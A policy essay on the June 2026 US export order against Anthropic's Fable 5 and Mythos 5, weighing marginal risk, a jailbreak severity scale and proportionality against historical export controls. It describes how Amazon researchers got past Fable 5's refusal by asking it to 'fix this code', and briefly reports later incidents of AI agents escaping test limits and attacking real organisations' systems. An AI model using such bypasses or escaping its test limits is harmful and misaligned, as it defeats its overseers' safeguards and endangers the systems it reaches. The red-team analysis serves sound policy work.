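These arguments support a general rule better than they support a verdict on any single measure. Suppose there are ten models like the one in the example, nine with a 1% chance of disaster and one with a 10% chance. A government that suspends all ten has a total of 590, where lower is better. A government that may never suspend a model, and always uses the narrow fix, has a total of 430, even though it handles the most dangerous model badly. If officials cannot tell the models apart and tend to choose the strongest measure, it is better to take away their power to suspend models. A government that can tell them apart does better than either, with a total of 365.

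The use-only position therefore depends partly on how well officials can tell a serious danger from a minor one, and its supporters can cite June 2026 as an example. But it also depends on punishment working after the event, which is doubtful when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service or a gang beyond the reach of American courts. Punishment is also no remedy when the harm is too large to repair. The pure version of the position goes further than the rule against suspensions in the example, because it would also stop the government from ordering the narrow fix. Developers might still make the fix voluntarily, as Anthropic eventually did with Fable 5, though it did so while a government order was keeping its product off the market.

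## How much danger a model adds to what is already available

A restriction on one AI model can prevent only the harm that attackers would do with that model and could not do otherwise. This harm is the model's marginal risk. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, losing the model is little more than a nuisance to them. Much of the technical argument over Fable 5 was about marginal risk, but the two sides were measuring the marginal risk of different things.

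### Marginal risk and total danger

The total danger of a capability is the harm people can be expected to do with it, wherever they get it. The marginal risk of a model is a difference between two worlds that are alike except that one of them has the model:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals with existing tools would do 100 units of harm in a year by exploiting software flaws, and a new model would raise that to 104. The total danger would be 104 units, and the model's marginal risk would be the 4 units it adds. An official who justifies banning the model by citing all 104 units overstates the benefit of the ban, which can prevent at most 4.

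Marginal risk can also be negative. If defenders use the new model to fix enough security holes that the year's harm falls from 100 to 97, the model's marginal risk is −3. Banning it would then increase harm, even without counting lost business.

How much danger a model adds depends on which attackers and other tools would exist without it, and what those tools would cost. A model that does a harmful task at a tenth of the previous cost adds risk even though the task was already possible. Showing that other models can do the same task is therefore enough to answer the concern only if they do it about as cheaply and reliably.

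The idea entered AI policy mainly through the debate on openly released models, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can recall. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers kept showing that such a model could help with some crime without checking whether a web search would have helped as much. They proposed that anyone claiming a risk should identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of what the models add, assess how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and state the remaining uncertainties. Most of the earlier studies they examined had skipped at least one of these steps. In one worked example, they thought open models added little risk to the automated search for software vulnerabilities at the time, partly because attackers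 already had automated tools and defenders could use the models as well. They thought the added risk was substantial for fake sexual images of real people.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same test in its July 2024 report on open models, and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. Developers then adapted the test for their own safety policies, comparing their models with those of competitors. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had already passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025.

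### What the bypass gave an attacker

Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic gave Amazon's report, describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to "fix this code", Fable 5 produced patches, according to Kahn (2026) in *‘Fix this code’*. The researchers turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that tested whether the patches worked.

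Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris mentions only test scripts. They may mean the same thing, since the natural way to test a patch is to try to exploit the flaw it is supposed to fix. This overlap also makes the request hard to classify.

Moussouris goes too far in concluding that this was no bypass, on the grounds that finding, fixing and testing is what defenders do every day. As Kahn points out, a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so Fable 5 was doing much of the task it had just refused, and an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws. Moussouris also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence. Anthropic's new classifier showed that a fix was possible, but it did weaken the model for defence.

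Her reading has limits, because Anthropic chose her and she came to the case with firm views about rules of this kind. She had spent years renegotiating an earlier set of international export controls whose wording accidentally covered defensive security work. But she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has some reason not to embarrass herself in front of it. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", but that doesn't address her description of the report.

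An attacker could use the technique, then, but may not have needed it. Anthropic gave the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report to other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. It names three of them: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It then tried the single exploit demonstration on eight models, and all eight could produce it:

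- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, from Anthropic;
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI;
- Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI.

Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line of models, so if Haiku 4.5 can write the demonstration, the demonstration isn't evidence of a rare ability. The result also makes the repair look odd, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the attacker loses very little by being redirected.

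Anthropic ran these tests itself, however, and its account doesn't include the prompts, the number of attempts or the cost. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries "could" produce a demonstration, but is less useful than one that succeeds every time. Amazon's material may also have been too easy to reveal differences between the models, since known vulnerabilities in open-source code may have been in the training data of all of them.

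The tests are good evidence that nothing in Amazon's report required Fable 5, which is a narrower claim than the one Anthropic draws from them. They don't show what "fix this code" would get out of Fable 5 on a large, unfamiliar program where weaker models fail. To find out, someone would have to give Fable 5 with the bypass, and GPT-5.5 without it, the same unfamiliar programs and budget, then count the serious flaws each found and the working exploits each produced. A lack of uplift in one scenario doesn't establish a lack of uplift in others, but thezvi writes as if the matter were closed, saying that Fable 5 provided no uplift over Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in a scenario with "fake code". By Moussouris's account, some of that code was real.

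About a hundred security professionals made the broader claim in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that AI had been doing both at superhuman levels since the previous year. Their experience gives the claim some weight, since many of them use these models at work. But Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, and public measurements of how well models exploit flaws contradict that part of the claim.

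Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged its safeguards favourably. That verdict concerns how hard the safeguards are to get past, which doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by getting past them. The press hasn't corroborated the verdict either; Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats it on Anthropic's word.

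### The model underneath

The officials' argument that Mythos 5 lay behind Fable 5's safeguards was better than the one based on the contents of Amazon's report. On this view, the main concern is that three ordinary words got through safeguards Anthropic had called its strongest, days after launch, and that somebody with worse intentions might get further. The patches and test scripts hardly matter by comparison. Coinlive reports that David Sacks made this argument in a post. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, an official told Axios that the government did not see the same risk in other models on the market because they do not exceed Mythos's level.

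The official was largely right about the level. The day before the order, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview, the April model, scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (one to five). Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview. On the security firm Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks, Anthropic reported 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

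Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview had an advantage in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose in May to 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits for finding vulnerabilities, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this area is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

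This distinction weakens the government's use of the Amazon report. The bypass mostly got Fable 5 to find and fix flaws, where the underlying model's lead is smallest. Its lead is large in building exploits, but Haiku 4.5 could match the report's one demonstration of that.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the same two models directly. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per model, the gap on the first simulation could be due to chance. If the models were equally good, nine successes would split 6 to 3 or more unevenly over a third of the time. The networks were also small and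 undefended, and the attacker started with a foothold inside. AISI's results point the same way as Epoch AI's, which makes a real lead more likely, but neither organisation tested Mythos 5 or the bypass.

The government's argument also depends on a small bypass making a large one likely. A small bypass is weaker evidence of a large one if strong safeguards often fail in small ways too. Suppose officials had given a 5% chance to a universal jailbreak turning up within a month, and suppose a minor bypass appears in the first week 90% of the time when a universal one is within reach. If minor bypasses also appear 70% of the time when it isn't, Amazon's finding raises the chance from 5% to only about 6%. If they appear 10% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises to about 32%, and alarm is reasonable.

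Anthropic's wide safety margin makes the first case more plausible, because somebody will soon find a gap in a margin that wide. AISI's reported progress towards a universal jailbreak gave officials a better reason to worry, because it concerned the danger itself.

None of these tests covers distillation, which means training another model on Mythos's answers. Albergotti mentions that China could try to copy Mythos this way. Someone doing that might want thousands of unremarkable answers, and comparing exploits would not show what they had gained.

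### Scoring a jailbreak

The common scale that Anthropic proposed on 30 June rates the severity of a jailbreak by four criteria. Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools, including weaker AI models, so it is the same as marginal risk. Breadth is how many offensive tasks or targets the jailbreak works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and discoverability is how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

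Anthropic did not assign numbers to the criteria, but scoring each one from 0 to 3 shows how the scale might work. The comparison is with a hypothetical universal jailbreak that a team of specialists found after months of work, keeps secret, and can repeat only with skilled prompting and many retries.

| Criterion | Reported bypass | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
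| Breadth | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 7 |

The bypass scores 0 for capability gain, based on Anthropic's tests. It scores 1 for breadth because it unlocks one kind of task, though it works on any program a user pastes in. It scores 2 for ease because the request takes no skill but the scripts took manual work. Anyone might find the request "fix this code" by chance, and it has been available to read in Fortune since 15 June.

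Adding the scores doesn't work, because it gives almost equal totals to a jailbreak that adds nothing and one that gives access to the best hacking model in the world. A better rule would use capability gain to decide whether a jailbreak can be serious at all, and ease and discoverability to decide how fast to respond. The scores also need revisiting, since discoverability would jump from 0 to 3 if a member of the specialist team posted the method online.

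The scale would have narrowed the June dispute without settling it. If the bypass gave access to the stronger model's full abilities, as Fox Business reported, it would score 3 for capability gain and probably 3 for breadth, bringing the total to 11. Both sides could have agreed on the other two scores and spent Friday afternoon testing that claim.

According to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Politico reported on 18 June that Anthropic and the White House were working on a standard that would score how far a bypass went, which capabilities it made reachable, and whether the exposed behaviour had real operational effects. In the 30 June version, actual damage is no longer a criterion, but it helps define the most severe class. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures for that class as soon as it has confirmed the severity.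 It calls this version a work in progress.

The company whose jailbroken model started the argument helped write the scale for scoring jailbreaks, with co-drafters that include other companies that sell AI products. The criteria are sensible, and an outsider might well have chosen the same ones. The drafters' commercial interests are more likely to affect the details, especially what counts as an existing tool. If a developer's own earlier models count, every capable model it releases lowers the score of the next jailbreak.

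### When every step is small

This is a general weakness of judging models by marginal risk. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 10% to the danger already present, and compares each new model with a world that includes the earlier ones. If every model adds the full 10%, each one passes, but the danger more than doubles after eight releases and is more than ten times the original level after twenty-five.

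AI models improve fast enough that small differences between releases add up. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. At the February rate, a model released one month after its predecessor would handle tasks about 16% longer, and over a year the length would grow almost sixfold. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean more danger, but small increases in danger would add up in the same way.

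Rival developers can produce the same result without any steps. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no danger because the other one exists, though together they may have added a great deal. The clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies lend themselves to this reasoning, but a company that refuses to use it may achieve nothing except losing customers to one that does.

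The right comparison depends on the rule. An order against one company's model leaves everything else available, so the right measure is marginal risk, the danger that the model adds to what is already there. For a rule that covers all developers, the right comparison is with what would be available if they all complied. A regulator can also compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, so that increases in danger over time stay visible.

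Seven of the eight models Anthropic tested come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the US government could have restricted those as well. (Whether it should have treated the companies alike is partly a legal matter.) The results for these seven show that an order against Fable 5 alone would achieve little against this technique, but they don't show that a wider order would also achieve little. The eighth model, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese. If it can do the same work, attackers would have a substitute even under an order against every American developer. The case against any American control on this behaviour therefore depends heavily on one Chinese model and on a test that Anthropic ran.

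### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict something that people could get elsewhere. For much of the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition. The danger was real, since encryption that officials could not break would hide foreign governments and criminals from American intelligence. Companies could readily export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, short enough for a computer to try every possible key. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university workstations.

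Critics of the Fable order immediately cited this history. Kahn recalls that in 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed encryption code on T-shirts, with a notice that the shirt was a munition, and encouraged people to wear them across the border. Moussouris proposed a new shirt with "fix this code" on the front. flyingpenguin concludes that the US government handicapped its own companies while the technology spread everywhere its rules could not reach.

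The record mostly supports that. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. It found that the controls also weakened security at home, because companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product and often sold Americans the weak one. But it recommended that the controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Foreigners could buy specialist encryption products from many vendors, but far fewer took the trouble than would have used encryption built into popular American software. The controls slowed the spread of built-in encryption, which gave intelligence agencies time to adapt.

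In 1999 researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. One of the researchers worked for Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption software and wanted the export controls lifted. Only 167 of the products, about a fifth, were known to use strong encryption. That was still plenty for anyone determined to have it, but a count of alternatives, whether encryption products or AI models, means little until somebody checks which of them can do the same job as the restricted product.

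In January 2000 the government let companies export encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time technical review. Foreign competition was one reason, along with lobbying by the software industry, bills in Congress and a court case over whether source code counts as speech. The old rules were still doing damage in 2015, when security researchers found that many websites accepted the weak "export" keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

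A frontier model is harder to reproduce than encryption software. A competent programmer abroad could write a strong encryption program from a published description, whereas building a rival to Mythos 5 takes scarce chips, a great deal of money and some months. Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 roughly four months apart, with wide uncertainty. Luta Security also expects many foreign and openly released systems to match Fable and Mythos within months. Controlling the skills in which no other model matches Mythos 5 might therefore gain a few months, as the encryption controls gave intelligence agencies some years. Controlling its ability to find and fix flaws in a file of code would gain no time if Kimi K2.7 performs as Anthropic reports.

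## Whether a restriction fits the danger it names

Even when a model adds real danger, officials can aim a restriction at the wrong people or keep it in place too long. How well a restriction fits a danger depends on three questions:

- Does it reach the dangerous conduct?
- Does it reach much else besides?
- Would a milder measure do about as well?

We can't judge whether a restriction fits a danger until someone has named the danger. A night curfew, for example, is a fairly good response to street fighting but does nothing about tax fraud. In June 2026 officials named at least four dangers: the bypass that Amazon found, use of the models by foreign military intelligence, a China-linked group's suspected access to Mythos, and the poor state of the government's own cyber defences. The same order could address one of these without addressing the others.

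### How courts test for fit

Judges in the European Union ask similar questions under the name of proportionality. The idea goes back to nineteenth-century Prussia, where administrative courts used it to restrain the police. A court works through four steps:

1. The measure must have a legitimate aim, such as public health or security.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it actually helps to achieve that aim.
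3. It must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well.
4. Its burdens must not be out of proportion to its benefits.

In 1979, the European Court of Justice considered a German ban on selling fruit liqueurs with less than 25% alcohol, which kept out the French blackcurrant liqueur Cassis de Dijon. The German government argued that the ban protected health, because weak spirits get people used to drinking, and protected buyers from watered-down products. The court accepted both aims as proper. But Germans could already buy plenty of other weak alcoholic drinks, so the ban did little for their health, and a label stating the strength would have informed buyers just as well.

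The necessity step rules out a restriction only if a milder one would work as well. In the earlier invented example, the full suspension passes this step because it removed 90% of the expected harm and the narrow fix removed 80%. A court that stopped there would uphold the suspension, even though it fails on balance at a 1% chance of disaster, when it prevents 10 more units of harm than the fix but costs 35 more.

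EU judges also give lawmakers wide discretion. In 1990 the same court upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. It held that it would strike down such a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", so a restriction can pass the court's review and still be a poor choice.

American courts use a related test, the less restrictive alternative, which asks whether a rule that restricts people less would serve the same purpose. In 1951 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Madison, Wisconsin, requiring milk sold there as pasteurised to come from a plant within five miles of the city centre. The city could have inspected plants further away instead. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) the court kept a law against showing sexual material to children online on hold, partly because parents could install filters, which restricted adults less and also worked on foreign websites. Judges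 apply the test to some kinds of rule, notably limits on speech, and usually demand much less justification when a government regulates trade. Whether the test binds the Commerce Department is a separate legal question, but anyone choosing a policy can apply it.

### A rule about nationality

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order restricted access to Anthropic's models based on who people were, regardless of what they asked the models to do. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before releasing the models to any destination or any "foreign person" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

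The danger he cited was much narrower. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation he relied on concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the two models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for restricting every foreign person on those grounds, regardless of country or purpose. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce normally uses such letters to control sales to particular customers, such as American companies' exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

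There is a reasonable case for extending the rule beyond hostile countries. Anthropic already blocked users in China, so a rule limited to hostile countries would mostly have repeated what the company was doing. A Chinese agency that wanted Fable 5 would more likely have used an account in a friendly country. But it could also have used an American account, with a stolen identity or help from a willing American, and a rule about foreign users does little to stop that.

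The legal definition of "foreign person" makes the fit worse. Under US export rules, the term excludes US citizens, permanent residents and refugees. The user's home country and behaviour made no difference. A Chinese citizen with a green card could lawfully have used Fable 5 under the order, while a British engineer on a work visa could not.

The order also covered Anthropic's own staff. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born. Many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents, so they overstate the effect when they conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the companies' engineers out of their own best models. But any foreign engineer who worked on Fable 5's safeguards would have lost access to the model that officials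 wanted repaired.

Nationality was the wrong test for guarding against the bypass, because the request "fix this code" works for anyone who types it. As written, the order would have left an American criminal free to use Fable 5 with the same flawed filter and stopped a Canadian hospital from using it at all. The bypass is an even weaker reason to restrict Mythos 5, because that model's approved users already had the abilities the bypass was supposed to expose.

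In practice the order did reach American criminals, because Anthropic couldn't tell users apart and switched everything off. Better login checks would have solved only part of that problem. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that companies build a model into internal tools, customer services and automated agents, which send it requests without anyone logging in. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of people using other companies' software. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) observes that export rules developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, and are poorly suited to a service that anyone can call at any moment.

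The rule as written missed much of the danger from the bypass. The shutdown it produced covered that danger completely, but also stopped all other use of the two models. If Lutnick intended the shutdown, as his reported reply to Amodei suggests, he chose a measure that was suitable against the bypass but very broad.

Officials' later decisions also suggest that nationality was not the real concern. On 26 June they let foreign staff at approved organisations use Mythos 5. They lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. The company restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, which would make no sense if foreign access had been the danger.

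The nationality rule better fits the danger that a foreign company might copy the model through distillation, which means training its own system on the model's answers. Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will use this argument in court, and notes that Anthropic has accused foreign developers, including China's DeepSeek, of distillation. The people doing the copying would probably be foreign, but they would have good reason to hide their location, and Anthropic could look for the pattern of their questions without blocking other foreign users.

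### The milder measures

At least five milder measures were conceivable in June. Each would have stopped something different.

| Measure | What it would have stopped | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline to fix the flaw | The reported technique, once the deadline had passed | Attackers who used the technique before then, and other bypasses |
| A stronger classifier | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique, by Anthropic's figures | Other bypasses, and more refusals for honest programmers |
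| Trusted access | Most misuse by the general public, including through bypasses nobody has found yet | Insiders and stolen credentials, and a public without Fable 5 |
| Identity checks | Some foreign agencies and copiers, and people who fear being traced | Attackers with false papers, and verified users who misuse the model |
| A short pause with an end date | Whatever the full suspension stopped, for as long as the pause lasted | The same flaw afterwards, unless engineers used the time to fix it |

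Lutnick could have combined these options by pausing Fable 5 for a week, requiring Anthropic to block the technique before restoring the model, and leaving Mythos 5 with its approved users. On Friday night, this would have done as much against the bypass as the actual order did. It would later have led to roughly what officials accepted on 30 June, which was a new classifier and some promises.

The administration replies that it tried something milder first and Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the administration would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But Anthropic's refusal of a request doesn't show that it would have defied a binding order to do the same thing. It complied with the actual order within five hours. Lutnick could have delayed the licence requirement or exempted a repaired Fable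 5, much as he later exempted approved users of Mythos 5.

Trusted access is less secure than it sounds. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that in April outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model. Still, if the worry was a suspicious organisation on the Mythos list, officials had reportedly already asked Anthropic to cut off the telecommunications firm, a remedy that affected one customer.

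Identity checks would have helped more against copying and foreign agencies than against the bypass. They are already routine at banks, but Anthropic could hardly have checked all its customers by the end of that Friday. Checks also take some privacy from honest users, and they don't stop a user who passes them and then attacks a hospital.

The government wanted to harden its own systems first. The sensible way to give defenders a head start is to let them use the model before the public can. The June order took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well, for two weeks. That made it partly counterproductive against this danger, so it is hard to justify even at the suitability step.

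None of the five would reliably keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and neither would a rule that the service could get around by using an American's password.

### What a rule can attach to

The June order named one developer and two models, and it distinguished between users. A lawmaker writing a permanent rule has to choose whether to target developers, models, users, or a use, such as breaking into a computer. The choice affects how well the rule fits the danger, because each kind of rule covers only what it targets.

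Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should mainly apply to the large companies that develop it. Dean Ball is the policy analyst who later criticised the June order, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

They first explain the problems with rules that apply to models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. That figure was a rough proxy for danger, and it was soon outdated. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was almost certainly below the threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Companies and regulators could also keep arguing about what to count, such as the computing spent on a training run that crashed and had to restart.

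A lawmaker could apply the rule to any model with a dangerous ability, rather than use a proxy for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

Rules about uses have the opposite weakness and apply too widely. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans from businesses that used AI in decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write a plan, because the site's algorithm in a sense decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules also put the burden on the wrong people when the problem lies in the model, because a customer can't be expected to detect that a developer has accidentally trained a model to deceive its users.

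Their alternative would apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. A covered company would have duties concerning its work as a whole, including how it guards its secrets, vets its staff, tests its models and uses them internally. They leave open how strict these duties should be. The options range from public disclosure, to independent auditors and a chief risk officer, to constant inspections like those at nuclear plants.

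They compare banks with drug companies. Regulators can approve a pill because its maker's later actions rarely make the pills already on the shelf more dangerous. But a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Fable 5 was much more like the bank's product. Whether the underlying model was fit for the public or only for vetted specialists depended on the filters Anthropic ran around it, which it could change at any time.

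Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a company could avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and banking regulators have long experience with such tricks, which would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller companies, which the law would not cover. They admit they have no very good answer to this, and suggest spending heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. This second objection has become stronger since they wrote. If the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce Amazon's exploit demonstration, as Anthropic reports, a law based on American spending would address only part of the problem.

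A $1 billion spending threshold also doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, so a law of this kind could still be blunt if it imposed the same burdens on both regardless of their records. And when someone finds a flaw in a model that is already public, an official still has to decide what to do about it, possibly by the end of the day. The law could settle beforehand who must report the flaw, to whom, and how long the developer has to fix it.

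The June order applied only to Anthropic, but it wasn't developer-based regulation in this sense, because it imposed no duties on how the company ran its business. The promises Anthropic made to get the order lifted, such as reporting significant jailbreaks, are closer to that kind of regulation.

### Whether later events vindicated the order

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents escaped the limits of a test or attacked the systems of real organisations. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 was one of the models involved in Anthropic's cases. These incidents are substantial evidence that officials were not imagining the danger in June.

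The incidents do little to justify the June order, though, because they arose largely in the companies' own testing and training. Foreign customers did not cause them, so banning those customers would not have prevented them. Withdrawing Fable 5 from the public would not have prevented them either, since a company can keep running agents internally when its customers have no access. Inside Anthropic, the order applied only to foreign staff, so American employees could still have set up the same badly isolated tests.

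Measures that would have fitted the danger include rules on sealing off test environments, monitoring agents during training, and letting outsiders inspect both. This strongly supports Ball and Ramakrishnan, who had warned a year earlier that rules about a model's properties would miss risks from a developer's internal systems and procedures.

A government that intervened in the same way again would be stopping the wrong activity, even if the incidents justify a general readiness to intervene.

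### Commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014

The Fable order lasted eighteen days, too short a time to show the long-term effects of an overbroad control, whereas American controls on commercial satellites lasted fifteen years.

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped review the failure. US officials feared that the engineers' advice would help China build more reliable missiles, since rockets and missiles share much of their technology. Congress reacted in 1998 with a law that moved all commercial communications satellites and their parts to the munitions list, the government's list of weapons and military equipment. The change took effect in March 1999.

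The dangerous conduct was giving technical help to Chinese rocket engineers. The law addressed this by requiring government monitors at launches and a licence for anyone who helped investigate a crash. But Congress treated every commercial satellite as a weapon, so the law also restricted many ordinary parts and the sale of a television satellite to Canada. It even applied to foreign satellites that contained a controlled American part. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites without such parts as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American arms regulations. China launched several of them on its own rockets.

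Something similar began within weeks of the Fable order. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They also treat the Chinese developer Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, the day after the order, as a response to it. A frontier model takes much longer than a day to build, so the order can have affected only the timing of the release and its marketing.

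The amount of business lost to the satellite controls is disputed. A Commerce Department survey published in 2014 drew answers from almost 3,800 companies and other organisations in the space industry. They attributed roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales to export controls from 2009 to 2012, or $250 million to $500 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, had earlier claimed a loss of $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year.

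The estimates cover different periods, but that doesn't explain an at least fourfold gap. Companies answering the survey could report only the sales they knew they had lost, not sales to customers who never contacted them. They also had a reason to exaggerate, since most wanted looser rules. The trade group's larger figure seems to depend on blaming the controls for most of the American decline. By its count, the American share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, but that comparison starts four years before the controls did. During the same decade, the telecommunications boom collapsed and European manufacturers became stronger competitors. Customers worldwide order only a couple of dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can change market shares substantially. The controls very probably reduced American companies' sales, but nobody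 has cleanly separated that loss from losses with other causes.

Even a modest loss counts against a restriction that adds no security. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. Congress then allowed the president to move them, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites came under the Commerce Department's lighter rules. Sales to China and launches on Chinese rockets remained banned, and the most sensitive satellites stayed on the munitions list. The government kept the restrictions that fitted the original danger and dropped much of what had burdened trade with allies.

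The correction took fifteen years largely because Congress had written the whole category into law, so officials who thought it too broad couldn't narrow it on their own. A single official could withdraw Lutnick's order, and he did so in under three weeks, before losses like the satellite industry's could build up.

### When only blunt tools are to hand

On the morning of 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Nearly all of them were harmless, but hardly anyone calls the order an overreaction. Officials couldn't tell which planes hijackers might control, the next attack might have been minutes away, and grounding every plane left hijackers none to use. The government reopened the airspace two days later under stricter security rules.

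The best objection to testing for fit is that in an emergency, officials may have only a blunt measure available, and the damage may be done before they can design a better one. This objection holds if the harm could arrive before a milder measure would work, the blunt measure stops the harm, and officials narrow the measure as soon as they can. It is less convincing if they had time to prepare something better and didn't.

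Part of the June order fits the danger it named. No law plainly allowed an official to order Anthropic to repair Fable 5. Anthropic itself wants Congress to create a power to block unsafe releases, which suggests that the existing tools were poor. Someone who sincerely believed that the bypass gave access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities, and who had spent the afternoon failing to get Fable 5 taken down, could reasonably have wanted it offline that night by any available means.

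The excuse is much weaker for Mythos 5, since its users were on a list and officials could have removed any they distrusted. It also doesn't justify the lack of preparation. The government had known about Mythos since April, and officials were discussing export controls before Fable 5 came out, so they had time to draft an order with a repair deadline and an exemption for vetted defenders.

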